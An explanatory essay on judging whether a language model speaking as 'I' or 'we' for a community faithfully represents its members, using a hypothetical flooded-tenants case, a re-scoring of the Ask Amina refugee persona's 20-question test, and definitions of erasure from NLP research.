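# Judging whether one model voice faithfully represents a whole community's experience

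## What it means for one model to speak for many people

A collective voice is a language model set up to answer in the first person as a community, based on many members' accounts. When someone asks what a move, a war or a prison term was like, the model answers as "I" or "we". It draws on an archive of testimonies, each of which is one person's own account of what happened to them and what it meant. Researchers have built such voices, or similar systems, for American political parties, Reddit forums and people in Detroit with experience of the criminal justice system. These voices are appealing because few people will read hundreds of interviews, and many would rather ask a question than open a report. But the person asking cannot tell from a fluent reply alone whether the voice represents everyone's experience or only the most common experience.

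Suppose a flood ruins a block of flats, and the landlord moves the 40 tenants elsewhere. An interviewer records all of them. For 28, the move meant losing their neighbours. For 8, it was a relief because their old homes were unsafe. The other 4 are deaf, and their main experience was that nobody told them anything. The landlord now wants to turn the interviews into one voice that its staff can question.

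The 8 relieved tenants and the 4 deaf tenants both had a minority experience, meaning one that few members of the community report, whether or not they belong to a recognised minority group. The relieved tenants may have nothing else in common. The deaf tenants' experience also differs in kind. Loss and relief are both responses to whether the move was good or bad, while "nobody told us anything" is about whether tenants were informed. A questionnaire limited to whether the move was good or bad would put those four tenants in one of the other two groups, and the landlord would never hear of the problem.

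### Four ways to build one

The easiest way to have a model speak for a community is to name the community in the prompt, the text that a developer or user gives the model before it answers. He, Chu and colleagues (2024) used this method as a comparison in *COMMUNITY-CROSS-INSTRUCT*, telling a model to pick the answer that best fitted the opinions of members of a named Reddit forum. The prompt contains none of the members' words, so the model relies on whatever it learned about the forum in training, including stereotypes. Strictly, this is not a collective voice because it isn't based on an archive, but its replies can look just like those of one.

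A developer who has an archive can use retrieval, which means keeping the archive outside the model, searching it for each question and pasting the passages found into the prompt. He and colleagues tried this with the 300 most relevant comments per question. *Does the United Nations need agents?* (Albrecht, 2025) describes Ask Amina, a simulated refugee that also uses retrieval, though AI agents gathered the material it draws on. Anything the search misses can reach the answer only through the model's general training.

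Developers can fine-tune an existing model on a community by continuing its training on the members' words. In an early example, *CommunityLM*, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) collected 4.7 million tweets from Republican users and as many from Democratic ones, and fine-tuned a copy of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on each set. They gave each copy the opening of a sentence, such as a politician's name followed by "is the", and had it write 1,000 continuations. A second program scored each continuation as negative, neutral or positive, and the researchers treated the average as the community's stance. For 30 public figures and social groups, the two averages correctly predicted, about 97 percent of the time, which party felt warmer toward the person or group in a national survey. A keyword search of the same tweets was right 93 percent of the time.

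That is a good result for a narrow question. The test reduces the thousand continuations to one number and checks only which party's number is higher. Around two thirds of the continuations were copies of tweets in the training data, so the model was largely repeating what members had already written. Users counted as Democrats only if they followed at least six Democratic politicians and no Republican, with a similar rule for Republicans, so people with mixed sympathies were excluded before training began. Jiang and colleagues themselves raised the danger of erasing individual voices and called their model "no substitute for deeper engagement with a community". *Geospatial AI, Dataverse Metadata, and the Study of Place-Based Government* (2026) still proposes the method for mapping partisan worldviews.

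Community-Cross-Instruct, a method from He and colleagues, produces a model that can answer questions, whereas GPT-2 could only continue a text. They gave GPT-4o, a much stronger model, batches of 50 comments on one topic from each of several forums, and had it write questions along with the answer each forum would give. They then fine-tuned a separate model for each forum on those pairs. The resulting voice therefore learns from GPT-4o's digest of what members wrote. GPT-4o also wrote the multiple-choice test and its answer key, part of which the researchers had people check. On political forums, Llama 3.1 8B scored 60 percent after this training and 22 percent with 300 comments in its prompt instead. The 22 percent is a poor guide to retrieval today, because this small model often failed to follow the long prompt and returned irrelevant text. More importantly, the same model scored 62 percent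 when its prompt named the forum but included no comments. The training did help GPT-3.5, which scored 59 percent against 51. Still, a high score on a test like this is weak evidence that a voice rests on what the community's members wrote.

The remaining approach sorts the archive first. Talk to the City is an open-source tool from the AI Objectives Institute, a non-profit. *How Can AI Be Used to Inform Policymaking?* (Turan and McKenzie, 2024) describes how the tool uses a language model to read all the contributions, draft a list of topics, extract each participant's main claims, file them under the topics and merge duplicates. By then the output was a report, with topics ordered by the number of claims each had attracted. An earlier version also let the user chat with a cluster, or group of similar contributions. Deger Turan demonstrated it in *Conversation with AI Objectives Institute*,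 a transcript from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs of a meeting that seems to date from autumn 2023. The demonstration used hour-long recordings of 13 Black residents of Detroit, many of them back from prison. The software put everything in the cluster into the model's prompt, and the conversation continued from there. On whether it would represent the community accurately, Turan told the ministry, "Not necessarily. Probably not," and recommended it as a research aid for finding what two clusters disagree about.

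### Three jobs for one voice

The landlord in the example might want any of three things from the model's voice, and it can do one well but another badly. The first is the most common answer tenants would give. The second is the range of things the move meant to tenants, and how many tenants each applied to. The third is a plausible tenant for staff to practise with before a difficult visit.

| What the voice does | Commonest answer | Range | Plausible member |
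|---|---|---|---|
| Always talks about the lost neighbours | Right every time | Leaves out 12 of 40 tenants | Convincing |
| Lists all three experiences with their numbers | Included | Complete | Nobody talks about their own life like this |
| Plays one tenant, drawn at random for each conversation | Right in about 7 conversations out of 10 | Appears only over many conversations | Convincing |

The scoring method can hide whether a voice reflects the range of members' answers or only the most common one. He and colleagues had the model answer each question twenty times and kept the majority answer. Suppose a tenants' voice matched the interviews perfectly, giving 14 answers about neighbours, 4 about relief and 2 about not being told. The majority vote would keep "neighbours" and discard the other six answers, so a cruder voice that answered "neighbours" all twenty times would get the same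 mark. This method, most-common-answer scoring, counts a voice as correct when it gives the answer that most members give. He and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may leave out members who are in the minority.

Wu and Bodhwani (2026) make a similar distinction in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of work on representing disagreement. They separate covering the views people hold, following one stated perspective and matching the share of a population that holds each view, and they argue that each aim needs its own evidence. Their categories differ slightly from the landlord's three jobs, since reporting the range includes both covering the views and matching the shares. They also give a hypothetical case in which a model gets the overall shares right but misrepresents each group. Two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question, and 80 percent of one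 group and 20 percent of the other say yes. The model swaps the two figures. It reports the correct total, (0.2 + 0.8) / 2 = 50 percent yes, but is off by 60 points on each group. A tenants' voice could make the same mistake by reporting 28, 8 and 4 correctly but attributing the relief to the deaf tenants.

Simulated survey respondents can each be believable and still misrepresent the population as a group. In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, Doudkin (2026) set up panels of up to 500 simulated people, each defined by a prompt with four traits such as age band and region, and asked them to tick the life events that applied to them. In a real American survey, 22.1 percent of respondents had visited an emergency room, but with two of the five models, no simulated person had. No model produced anyone who had married, had a child or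 been the victim of a crime, events that between 2.5 and 3.9 percent of real respondents reported. Each simulated person is believable, since most people have not recently experienced these events, but as a group they leave out experiences found in the real population. The models described that population better when Doudkin asked them directly what share of it would tick each option. The average error over nine comparisons fell from 12.4 percentage points to 6.3, and the direct estimates were more accurate in all nine.

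Models can also exaggerate how much identity shapes people's views. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found that four models reproduced the overall spread of survey answers reasonably well, but predicted an individual's answer no better than a lookup table of the usual answers from people with the same demographic traits. Political leaning explains about 1.5 percent of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but it explained up to 67 percent in the models' answers. A model with this fault, speaking to a landlord for a deaf tenant, would talk only about deafness. The larger models did no better than the small one, though the test went no further than Claude Sonnet 4.6, so later models may behave differently.

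Averages are also a poor guide to the spread of answers. In *Beyond Averages*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared models' responses with those from an unpublished Korean experiment on buying instant noodles. The models tracked changes between conditions fairly well, but on how many packets people bought, none matched the human spread better than a baseline that ignored the conditions. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) found that language models got fewer individual answers right than conventional statistical models but came closer to a realistic spread. All of these studies used surveys, and most of the simulated people were based on a few demographic traits rather than an interview, so the error rates may not apply to a voice based on forty full interviews. Even so, the studies show that a developer can't assume a voice covers the range of a community's experience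 just because it sounds right.

Sounding right is also the easiest of the three to demonstrate. In *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment*, Chu, He and colleagues (2024) imitated six online communities concerned with dieting and body image, once by fine-tuning a model on members' posts and once by retrieval. A classifier matched 75 percent of the fine-tuned model's posts to the right community, compared with 59 percent for retrieval and 74 percent for real posts. The fine-tuned posts were therefore as recognisable as real ones, but a model that wrote only each community's most typical post would be even more recognisable. Before training, Chu and colleagues also limited each community to 10,000 posts, keeping those most predictable to a language model, so they removed the most unusual posts from the larger communities.

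### What "I" adds

A summary can refer to "some residents", which is vague but lets the reader know that there are others. A model speaking as "I" can't do this, because a first-person speaker has to have lived one life. That is why Amina, in 404 Media's *The UN Made AI-Generated Refugees*, has one hometown, one month of flight and children to keep safe.

For the forty tenants, this means the developer must choose among three options. The "I" can have the majority's life, which leaves out 12 people. The software can instead draw a different tenant for each conversation. This is fair over the long run, but a staff member who has one conversation has a 90 percent chance of not meeting a deaf tenant, and after seven conversations the chance is still 48 percent (0.9 multiplied by itself seven times). Or the "I" can blend the tenants' accounts, as in "I miss my neighbours, though I was glad to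 get out of that building, and nobody told me a thing." Every clause has a source in the archive, so a checker who traced them one at a time would pass the sentence, even though none of the forty tenants gave that account.

"We" is easier to use accurately, because the model can say "most of us" or "four of us". But if only eight of forty people were glad to leave, an unqualified "we were glad to leave" attributes that feeling to all forty.

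The first person also changes what counts as an omission. A real tenant who talks only about her neighbours misleads nobody, because she is responsible only for her own story. If a model speaking for all forty tenants says the same thing, it leaves out almost a third of them, even if every sentence is true. Checking replies for false statements will therefore miss this omission, which is the most important fault here.

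The "I" is still appealing because people may engage more with something that seems like a person. In the meeting transcript from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, one participant, Yen-Lin Huang, expected to be more interested in talking with a virtual person than with a plain chat window. Turan had noticed something similar with the Detroit videos, which were recordings of real people: "when you actually hear someone's voice, that changes your orientation". A collective voice relies on the same effect without having a person behind it, so its makers should explain to listeners how the "I" relates to the people it came from.

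### A standard from health research

Health researchers already do a similar task in qualitative evidence synthesis, which combines the findings of several interview or observation studies by a stated method. The form they use most is meta-ethnography. *Meta-ethnography in healthcare research* (Sattar, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) explains it step by step, using a review of how patients and staff experience the disclosure of medical errors as its example. The guide separates three levels of material. First-order constructs are the participants' own words, as quoted in each study. Second-order constructs are the study researchers' interpretations of those words. Third-order constructs are the reviewers' interpretations of both, drawn from all the studies together.

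If one of the deaf tenants told the interviewer, "I saw the vans before I saw a letter," that would be a first-order account. The interviewer, writing up the flood, might call it exclusion from information. A reviewer comparing the flood study with studies of other evacuations might conclude that officials treat people they find hard to reach as people with nothing to decide. Each step moves further from what the tenant described, and each may be justified, provided that someone can trace the claim back to her account. A collective voice mixes these levels. If it answers "I felt shut out", the listener cannot know whether a tenant used those words, an interviewer supplied them or the model produced them by generalising.

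The procedure suits the problem well in other respects. Sattar and colleagues advise reviewers to copy material verbatim to preserve the original terms. They also expect a synthesis to explore exceptions and inconsistencies between accounts, although they note that reviewers often skip this. Scoring by the most common answer wrongly gives less weight to accounts that few people gave, and nothing in this procedure does that.

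However, these methods do not match the material behind a collective voice. They were made to combine studies, and meta-ethnography accepts only qualitative ones, in which a researcher has already supplied the middle level by interpreting what participants said. Raw testimony lacks that interpretation, and a model's output is neither a participant's words nor a researcher's documented reading of them. Sattar and colleagues also warn that thin descriptive material is hard to interpret further, and much of the material used for collective voices is very thin. For their retrieval version, Chu and colleagues cut each post off at twenty tokens, or word fragments. Scale is another difficulty, since reviewers call a synthesis large when it covers somewhere between forty and a hundred-odd studies, while an archive can hold many thousands of posts. To hold a voice to these standards, someone must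 first interpret the testimony as a study's researchers would have done, and record that interpretation where others can check it.

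## A published test of a refugee persona, scored again

Albrecht tested Ask Amina, the simulated refugee described earlier, on 20 questions and counted 16 answers as correct. Albrecht published each question and answer with the figure used to grade it, so anyone can check the grading.

Amina is a talking avatar built on OpenAI's models. It portrays a middle-aged woman in Metche, a camp in eastern Chad where most residents are Masalit, an ethnic group fleeing the war in Sudan's Darfur region. Software agents gathered several dozen surveys, reports and articles about the region, and a similar number of cultural items, including folklore, religious texts, local news and the online forums of Sudanese people abroad. Little of this material is testimony, and few people in Darfur can get online, so Amina speaks as "I" for the refugees based largely on what other people have written about them. This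 makes it at best a borderline collective voice.

For the test, Albrecht chose questions from four sources outside the agents' collection. One reply to each question was marked using most-common-answer scoring.

### The twenty questions

Four questions are based on *Standardised Expanded Nutrition Survey (East, South and Lake Region), 2021* (2022), a survey of 25 camps across Chad by UNHCR, the UN refugee agency. Three come from a February 2021 report on food aid. The matching data appear to be in *Food and Cash Assistance Post-Distribution Monitoring in Refugee Camps, December 2020* (2026), a survey of 2,956 households by UNHCR and the World Food Programme (WFP). Eight come from *War in Sudan* (2025), a press release that the Norwegian Refugee Council (NRC) issued with 22 other aid organisations. The last five use the monitoring behind UNHCR's *P21* (2024), which summarises interviews with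 582 households that had crossed the border a few days earlier.

| Source | Question | Figure used for marking | Amina's answer | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrition | Do you have anaemia? | Over 80% do | No diagnosis, but many are at risk | Wrong |
| Nutrition | Are you vaccinated for measles? | 96.4% are | Not sure | Wrong |
| Nutrition | Main source of food? | Over 80% food aid | Food aid | Right |
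| Nutrition | Did you breastfeed? | 90% did | Yes | Right |
| Food aid | Have you had an education? | 77% of women have not | Yes, some school | Wrong |
| Food aid | Have you ever borrowed money? | 58% have | Yes | Right |
| Food aid | Did you buy food with it? | 81% did | Yes | Right |
| NRC | Are most refugees in your camp women and children? | 90% are | Yes, nearly 90% | Right |
| NRC | Any school-aged children at home? | 96% of households | Yes | Right |
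| NRC | Are most children unable to attend school? | 83% lack access | Yes | Right |
| NRC | Do you depend on food aid? | 75% do | Yes | Right |
| NRC | Is the food aid enough? | Under 8% think so | No, not enough | Right |
| NRC | Biggest challenge for children? | 83% lack access to school | Education | Right |
| NRC | Who are most of those who fled? | 90% women and children | Women and children | Right |
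| NRC | How good is protection and education aid? | Most people lack it | Severely lacking | Right |
| Arrivals | Why did you flee? | 57% insecurity, 41% preventively | Violence | Right |
| Arrivals | Which of four hazards did you meet? | 36% assault, 32% extortion | Assault, extortion, illegal taxes | Right |
| Arrivals | Is any family still in Sudan? | 64% yes | Yes | Right |
| Arrivals | Why can't they join you? | 53% risk of arrest | Risk of arrest | Right |
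| Arrivals | Were your children at school in Sudan in 2023? | 54% were not | Yes | Wrong |

### What a right answer can hide

This marking rule does little harm when nearly everyone gives the same answer, as with the 96 percent of households that have school-aged children, but it matters more when answers are split. Amina's "yes" to borrowing earned a full mark, although 42 percent of respondents had not borrowed. Its answer that it had fled violence also earned a full mark, although 41 percent of households had left preventively. On another question, 53 percent named the risk of arrest as the main thing keeping their relatives in Sudan, so nearly half had some other main reason. The question offered lack of transport as one alternative. An aid agency might be able to help with transport, but a worker who had only talked to Amina would have no reason to think of it.

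Real refugees would also lose marks under this rule. A refugee picked at random has a 58 percent chance of giving the "right" answer on borrowing, a 57 percent chance on the reason for flight and a 36 percent chance of having been assaulted. Fifteen of the questions concern the respondent's own life. Adding up the published shares for these gives an average of 10 or 11 right answers, depending on how one treats questions that apply only to some people. With all five questions about the camp or the refugees in general also right, a typical refugee would score 15 or 16, about the same as Amina. This estimate is rough because it mixes several surveys. A persona that scored 20 would have had the most common experience in every respect, and there may be nobody like that in Metche.

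The score therefore doesn't measure how close Amina's answers are to the truth, and 100 percent wouldn't mean perfect fidelity. It also doesn't measure coverage, the share of answers that include a given group's main experience. Every one of Amina's answers could leave out the experience of someone who had never borrowed, had left before the fighting arrived and had no relatives in Sudan, without lowering the score.

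The wording of the questions also helped Amina's score. Twelve of the questions call for a yes or a no, and the right answer to ten of them is "yes". A program that printed "yes" every time would get 10 out of 12. Amina got 8, with ten yeses and two evasive answers. Albrecht marked its answers to the other eight questions all right, but several of those questions would be easy for anyone who knew only that refugees in Chad are short of food and schools.

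Albrecht reports no comparison with the same language model working without the gathered material, so nobody can tell whether the agents' research contributed anything to the 16 marks. The Reddit experiment showed that a model can score well when given little more than a community's name. Amina also twice cited the figure of "nearly 90 per cent" women and children, which sounds more like a briefing document on a camp than a resident talking.

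### The four misses

Two of the wrong answers overstate schooling. Amina had been to school, but 77 percent of the women in the food-aid survey had not. Its children had been at school in Sudan, but the children in 54 percent of the newly arrived households had not. An agency that took Amina's schooling as typical might put up written notices that many women cannot read.

These are also the only two questions to which the right answer was "no". Amina may overestimate how much schooling refugees have had, or it may tend to agree with whatever it is asked. Albrecht's questions can't show which. Also asking "Did you miss out on school?" would have helped, because a persona that merely agrees would say yes to both.

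The anaemia and measles misses are weaker evidence against Amina. UNHCR's (2015) nutrition survey template defines anaemia by blood haemoglobin level, which a woman would not know without a test result. The template records measles vaccination for children aged 9 to 59 months, so the 96.4 percent figure probably describes small children. Amina replied that it had no records and wasn't sure about itself or its children, and a real mother who had fled a war might well say the same.

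Some of the survey data also predate the camp, which Laroussi, who coordinated a project in Metche for Doctors Without Borders, dates to the end of 2023. Three of the four misses come from the nutrition and food-aid surveys, which were done in 2021 and 2020, before the war began in April 2023, and include refugees from the Central African Republic and Nigeria. The 77 percent without schooling may not describe the women who live in Metche now, in which case Amina's answer to that question could be typical. The age of the data is less likely to explain the other schooling miss, because that figure comes from people who arrived in 2024.

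### Counting each fact once

Some of the right answers rely on the same fact, so knowing that one fact earns two or three marks. Albrecht asked twice whether most refugees are women and children. The figure that 83 percent of children lack access to school answers two questions, and three others are about reliance on food aid.

Several questions are also about the camp or the refugees as a whole, so a correct answer shows knowledge of the situation but is little evidence that Amina can represent a life. For some of these questions, the source does not record what refugees answered. Albrecht's stated aim was to use questions that real people in the same population had been asked, but the rating of aid as "severely lacking" is based on a statement by aid organisations appealing for funds. The answer marked correct for children's biggest challenge is education, because 83 percent lack access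 to school, but NRC also reports that under 8 percent of households found their food aid sufficient, so "nutrition" would have been at least as defensible. Some of the press release's figures come from the same October 2024 monitoring as the arrival questions, so the four sources are not fully independent.

Even if all 20 questions were sound and separate, 20 is a small number. The Wilson interval is a standard formula for the range of true rates that fit a result from a few trials. With a score of p = 0.8 on n = 20 questions, and z = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, it is

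(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n) = (0.896 ± 0.200) / 1.192,

or about 58 to 92 percent. The formula treats the questions as independent draws from a larger pool. Repeated questions carry less information than that, so the real uncertainty is wider. Recounting the answers gives a sense of how much depends on the choice of questions.

| What counts | Right | Score | 95% interval |
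|---|---|---|---|
| All questions, as published | 16 of 20 | 80% | 58–92% |
| Anaemia and measles left out | 16 of 18 | 89% | 67–97% |
| Each repeated fact counted once | 12 of 16 | 75% | 50–90% |
| Only questions about the speaker's own life | 11 of 15 | 73% | 48–89% |
| Own life, repeated facts counted once | 9 of 13 | 69% | 42–87% |

The last row comes closest to what a user of Amina wants to know, but it is consistent with anything from a persona that is wrong more often than right to a very good one. None of the recounts corrects the marking rule.

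### A person who has lived through too much

The question about hazards offered physical assault, extortion, illegal taxes and mines. Amina claimed the first three, and Albrecht marked the answer right because assault was the hazard refugees reported most often, though only 36 percent reported it. If Albrecht had asked about each hazard separately, the most common answer would have been "no" every time, and by the same rule he would have marked Amina wrong on three of the four.

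The published totals don't show how many households faced all three hazards, but they limit the possible overlap. Since 32 percent reported extortion, at most 32 percent can have suffered both extortion and assault. If the two were unrelated, about 12 percent (0.36 × 0.32) would have suffered both. The true figure is probably higher, because a single attack can involve both.

Counting illegal taxes lowers the limit further. A monitoring summary on ReliefWeb, the UN's humanitarian information service, covers 3,855 households that arrived in September 2024, nearly all of them at the border town of Adré, where most refugees stop before moving on to camps such as Metche. Of these households, 15 percent reported extortion, 13 percent assault and 12 percent illegal taxes, so at most 12 percent had experienced all three. A majority, 59 percent, reported no violation of their rights. The rates vary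 widely by place and date, and in later monitoring UNHCR found that 40 percent of refugees reported no incident on the journey. But in every round a sizeable group arrived without such an experience, and Amina's answer leaves them out.

A model can easily produce a composite person like this by accident. Reports about the route list its dangers together, and rewriting that list in the first person creates someone who faced them all. Amina said "we faced many dangers", which is true of refugees in general, but when a woman says it about her own journey, it sounds like one family's story, and a far worse one than most families had.

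Combining majority answers can have the same effect, because few households may share all of them. In the arrivals survey, 57 percent fled insecurity, 64 percent had left family behind and 53 percent said those relatives could not follow because of the risk of arrest. If these answers were unrelated, 0.57 × 0.64 × 0.53, or about 19 percent of households, would share all three. Adding assault would lower the share to 7 percent.

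Albrecht marked each answer separately, so the score doesn't measure whether the answers are consistent with each other. In one answer, Amina has three children, and the eldest is of school age. In another, she says "my kids loved learning" at their school in Sudan before the family fled. Amina told 404 Media that the family left in June 2023, when the younger two would have been younger still. Both answers sound natural, but it is hard to see how they describe the same family.

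### Caveats and objections

Albrecht calls the experiment a preliminary pilot, warns that the sample is small and notes that Amina may answer differently when a question is repeated. The appendix gives only one answer per question, so readers can't tell how stable the score is. Albrecht also concedes that nobody outside OpenAI knows what its models were trained on, and the test material could be included. About two weeks later, Albrecht (2025) was less cautious, writing in *The role of AI Agents in humanitarian action* that the questions were "not included in her training data". The earlier paper supports only the narrower claim that the four sources were absent from the agents' collection.

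The same blog post reports objections from a May 2025 workshop where the university presented the personas to aid workers, mediators and development experts. One participant asked why anyone would present refugees as AI creations when millions of them "can tell their stories as real human beings". Others feared that talking to personas would reinforce aid workers' biases or might "sanitize or downplay real human suffering". UNU's event page, *AI agents in humanitarian action*, lists six speakers from the UN, the US military, Meta and humanitarian work. It identifies none as a refugee or a member of a refugee organisation, although Albrecht's paper recommends giving such organisations the power to approve or change a persona.

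The first objection would stand even if Amina were perfectly accurate, so it can't be resolved by a score out of 20. The worry about sanitising suffering is easier to check against the appendix, where all twenty of Amina's answers end with an offer to continue the conversation. The one about assault and extortion closes with "I'm happy to share!" Albrecht's marking ignored tone, so that answer earned the same mark as any other.

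Some participants did think personas could help aid workers examine their own assumptions before they meet real communities. For that purpose, it is a serious worry that Amina never answered "no". If a worker wrongly believes that most refugee women went to school and asks Amina whether it did, the answer will be yes.

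## Stating what the voice must carry before testing it

Albrecht's test didn't specify whose experiences Amina had to include, and a test of the tenants' voice could fail in the same way. Suppose a staff member asks what the move was like, and the voice answers, "We miss our neighbours." That is faithful to the 28 tenants who lost their neighbours, but not to the other 12. It is faithful about tenants' feelings but leaves out how the landlord handled the move. It is more faithful than an answer that invents a complaint, but less faithful than one that reports all three experiences. So before testing whether a voice is faithful, someone has to write down whom it must be faithful to, about what, and compared with what.

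Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that evaluating generative AI is a measurement problem like those in social science, where researchers define a vague idea precisely before building an instrument to measure it. Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* that people with no technical training can help debate the definition. They held workshops where blind and low-vision people in the UK, and residents of two Indian states, discussed what makes a picture of an object from their culture appropriate. For comparison, they had GPT-4o write criteria. Its list for a braille notetaker, a device for reading and writing by touch, included a display for visual feedback, which is useless to a blind person. An evaluator who leaves the definition to a model may test for the wrong thing.

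### Six things to write down

Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) define erasure for this purpose in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language). Erasure means playing down a person, group or experience that the output should reflect, in a way that repeats an unjust or unwanted pattern. To test for it, an evaluator has to fill in six components. In their main example, a program summarises a news article about a man's death and writes that he "died in an officer-involved shooting".

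| Component | What to decide | Police summary | Deaf tenants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Who or what the output may play down | The officers' role in the death | The experience that nobody told them anything |
| Object of analysis | Where to look | The summary | Twenty answers to "What was the move like?" |
| Background conditions | Which unjust or unwanted pattern the output may repeat | News media obscuring police violence | The landlord giving urgent news by phone and at the door, then assuming everyone heard it |
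| Base knowledge | What information the output should reflect | The article | All 40 interviews |
| Alternative | What a better output would be | "Police officers shot and killed him" | "Most of us lost our neighbours, eight of us were glad to leave, and nobody told the four of us who are deaf what was happening" |
| De-emphasis | How the output falls short of the alternative | The wording hides who fired | The answer omits the experience, or softens it to "communication could have been better" |

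Like the police summary, the softened answer mentions the problem but hides who caused it. False information can also play something down. Liu and colleagues cite British newspapers that hid the diver Tom Daley's bisexuality by calling him gay, although he had said he still fancied girls. A tenants' voice would do something similar if it attributed the majority's grief for lost neighbours to a deaf tenant.

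### How the verdict changes

If the evaluator names "the deaf tenants" as the target, instead of what happened to them, a voice can pass just by mentioning deafness. *A Tale of Two Identities* (Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,512 characters written by three language models with self-descriptions from 126 Americans. The models' minority characters dwelt on words such as "heritage" and "resilience", while the people wrote more about work, family and their daily lives. The models mentioned these groups constantly but did not represent them well. The study used 2024-era models and gave them demographic prompts, not interviews, but the evaluator should still make the experience the target.

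Whether we judge one answer or many matters most for a voice that plays one tenant drawn at random. A single answer about neighbours is no evidence against it, because seven in ten tenants would say the same. Thirty conversations without a deaf tenant are evidence against it, because a fair draw would produce that only about 4 percent of the time. Liu and colleagues found that researchers usually look for erasure in patterns across many outputs, but argue that one output can sometimes be enough. Here, "We all had plenty of notice" would be enough, because it speaks for every tenant.

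Suppose the interviewer never booked a sign language interpreter, so the archive holds 36 interviews, none of them with a deaf tenant. If the base knowledge is the archive, the model has left nothing out. If the base knowledge is what happened to everyone in the block, the model's answers are missing the deaf tenants' experience because the archive lacks it. Which applies depends on what the landlord tells its staff. Liu and colleagues note that users of a general question-answering system may expect it to know about non-Western traditions even if its developers trained it only on English text. Staff who believe they are talking to "the tenants" will likewise expect the answers to reflect all 40 of them.

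To confirm where the fault lies, the evaluator should examine the choice of interviewees instead of the answers. Liu and colleagues concentrate on outputs, but they allow for this. Adjusting the model wouldn't help, because it would have to invent the deaf tenants' accounts. Until someone interviews them, their absence also limits confidence in any claim about "the tenants".

An omission can be judged as erasure only against background conditions, such as a harmful pattern that it repeats. Liu and colleagues describe a program's summary of a news story about thieves in Edinburgh who posed as police officers to rob tourists. The summary dropped every mention of nationality. Liu and colleagues could not identify a harmful pattern that this omission repeated, so they did not call it erasure, and they weren't sure that including the nationalities would make the summary better.

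If the four people in the tenants' case had not been deaf and had mainly remembered scratched furniture, a voice that never mentioned the furniture would be just as incomplete, but an evaluator would struggle to call the omission erasure. Leaving out the relief of the other eight could be erasure, though. They were relieved because their homes were unsafe, and if the landlord had a history of ignoring safety complaints, silence about their relief would repeat that pattern. Since a voice can be unfaithful without erasing anyone, an evaluator should report every missing experience and then note which omissions are also erasure.

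The same answers can pass or fail depending on which alternative is chosen. If 2 of 20 answers mention that nobody told the deaf tenants anything, that matches their 10 percent share of the community. The voice passes if it should report experiences in proportion, but it fails if it should report all three every time, because 18 of 20 staff members would hear nothing about the problem. Liu and colleagues raise a similar doubt about Schwöbel and colleagues (2023), who compared how often a model named each country as the speaker's home with that country's share of the world's English speakers. It isn't clear why the two should match. For the landlord, reporting the problem every time makes more sense, since a failure to warn people needs fixing even if it affected only four of them.

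### What looser definitions can measure

Liu and colleagues compared nine papers on erasure, some of which gave much shorter definitions. Dev and colleagues (2022) define it as a "lack of adequate representation of members of a particular social group". An evaluator can count how often the group appears, but must first decide how much representation is adequate. Gallegos and colleagues (2024) define it as "omission or invisibility of the language and experiences of a social group". This suits a collective voice better because it includes experiences, but it doesn't specify which experiences the voice should include or how visible they should be. Both definitions are about social groups, so neither clearly covers the eight relieved tenants.

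Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, instead treat an utterance as something a speaker does, such as making a request or a promise. They define an erasing act as one that disempowers people by treating those in an unjust social hierarchy as more alike than they are. They list patterns that an evaluator can count, including denying that a group exists, minimising its suffering and dismissing its needs because it has few members. But they judge utterances one at a time and acknowledge that erasure is hard to identify when it consists of an absence. For example, a voice could talk about lost neighbours in all twenty answers without producing one erasing sentence.

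The table applies each definition to three possible faults in the tenants' voice.

| Definition | Never mentions the lack of information | "We all had plenty of notice" | "Our deaf neighbours were so brave" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of adequate representation | Depends on what counts as adequate | Unclear | Probably passes, since it mentions them |
| Omission or invisibility | Erasure | Erasure | Erasure, if nothing else is said of them |
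| Corvi and colleagues | Not detected | Erasure | Demeaning, because it reduces them to a flattering trait |
| Liu and colleagues, with the components above | Erasure | Erasure | Erasure, because their experience is missing |

An evaluator using the six-component definition catches all three, but only because they have already written down what a good answer contains. Using the definition also takes more work, and evaluators who write different alternatives will reach different verdicts. Liu and colleagues developed the definition by reviewing earlier research and discussing examples. They did not have separate evaluators apply it to the same outputs and compare the results, so how closely evaluators would agree is unknown.

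### The value judgement

One objection is that whoever chooses the background conditions can choose the verdict. Liu and colleagues accept that judging erasure is "inherently normative", meaning that it depends on a view of what is better or worse. They respond by stating that view openly so that others can examine it. This is reasonable because leaving the view unstated doesn't remove it. Most-common-answer scoring also rests on a value judgement, namely that a voice can leave out 12 of the 40 tenants without losing a mark.

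But stating a judgement openly doesn't make it a good one. The landlord could write that tenants tend to exaggerate after a flood and then prefer whichever voice complained least. The specification should therefore give evidence for each background condition, such as records of how the landlord sent its notices, and tenants should be able to challenge it.

Engelmann and Susser (2026), in *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, object to using accuracy as the standard. They cite Safiya Noble's finding that image searches for doctors returned mostly men and searches for nurses mostly women. The results roughly matched the American workforce, but arguably helped to keep women's status low. Similarly, a tenants' voice might accurately say "only four of us" and give the landlord an excuse to do nothing. They add that any fixed target can hide disagreement within a group,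 and that a technical procedure can't settle what counts as just. These are good reasons not to treat a specification as neutral or final, but they don't justify testing without one. Engelmann and Susser still regard inaccuracy as a useful warning sign, and they want the political choices behind claims of accuracy made explicit.

### Who belongs, and who may say so

Where someone draws the community's boundary determines whom the voice must represent faithfully. *Towards participatory speech dataset curation* (2026), a plan for collecting recordings of queer people's speech, includes anyone who identifies as queer and discusses who might be left out and why. Recruiting through Queer in AI, a network of researchers, would favour English speakers from richer countries.

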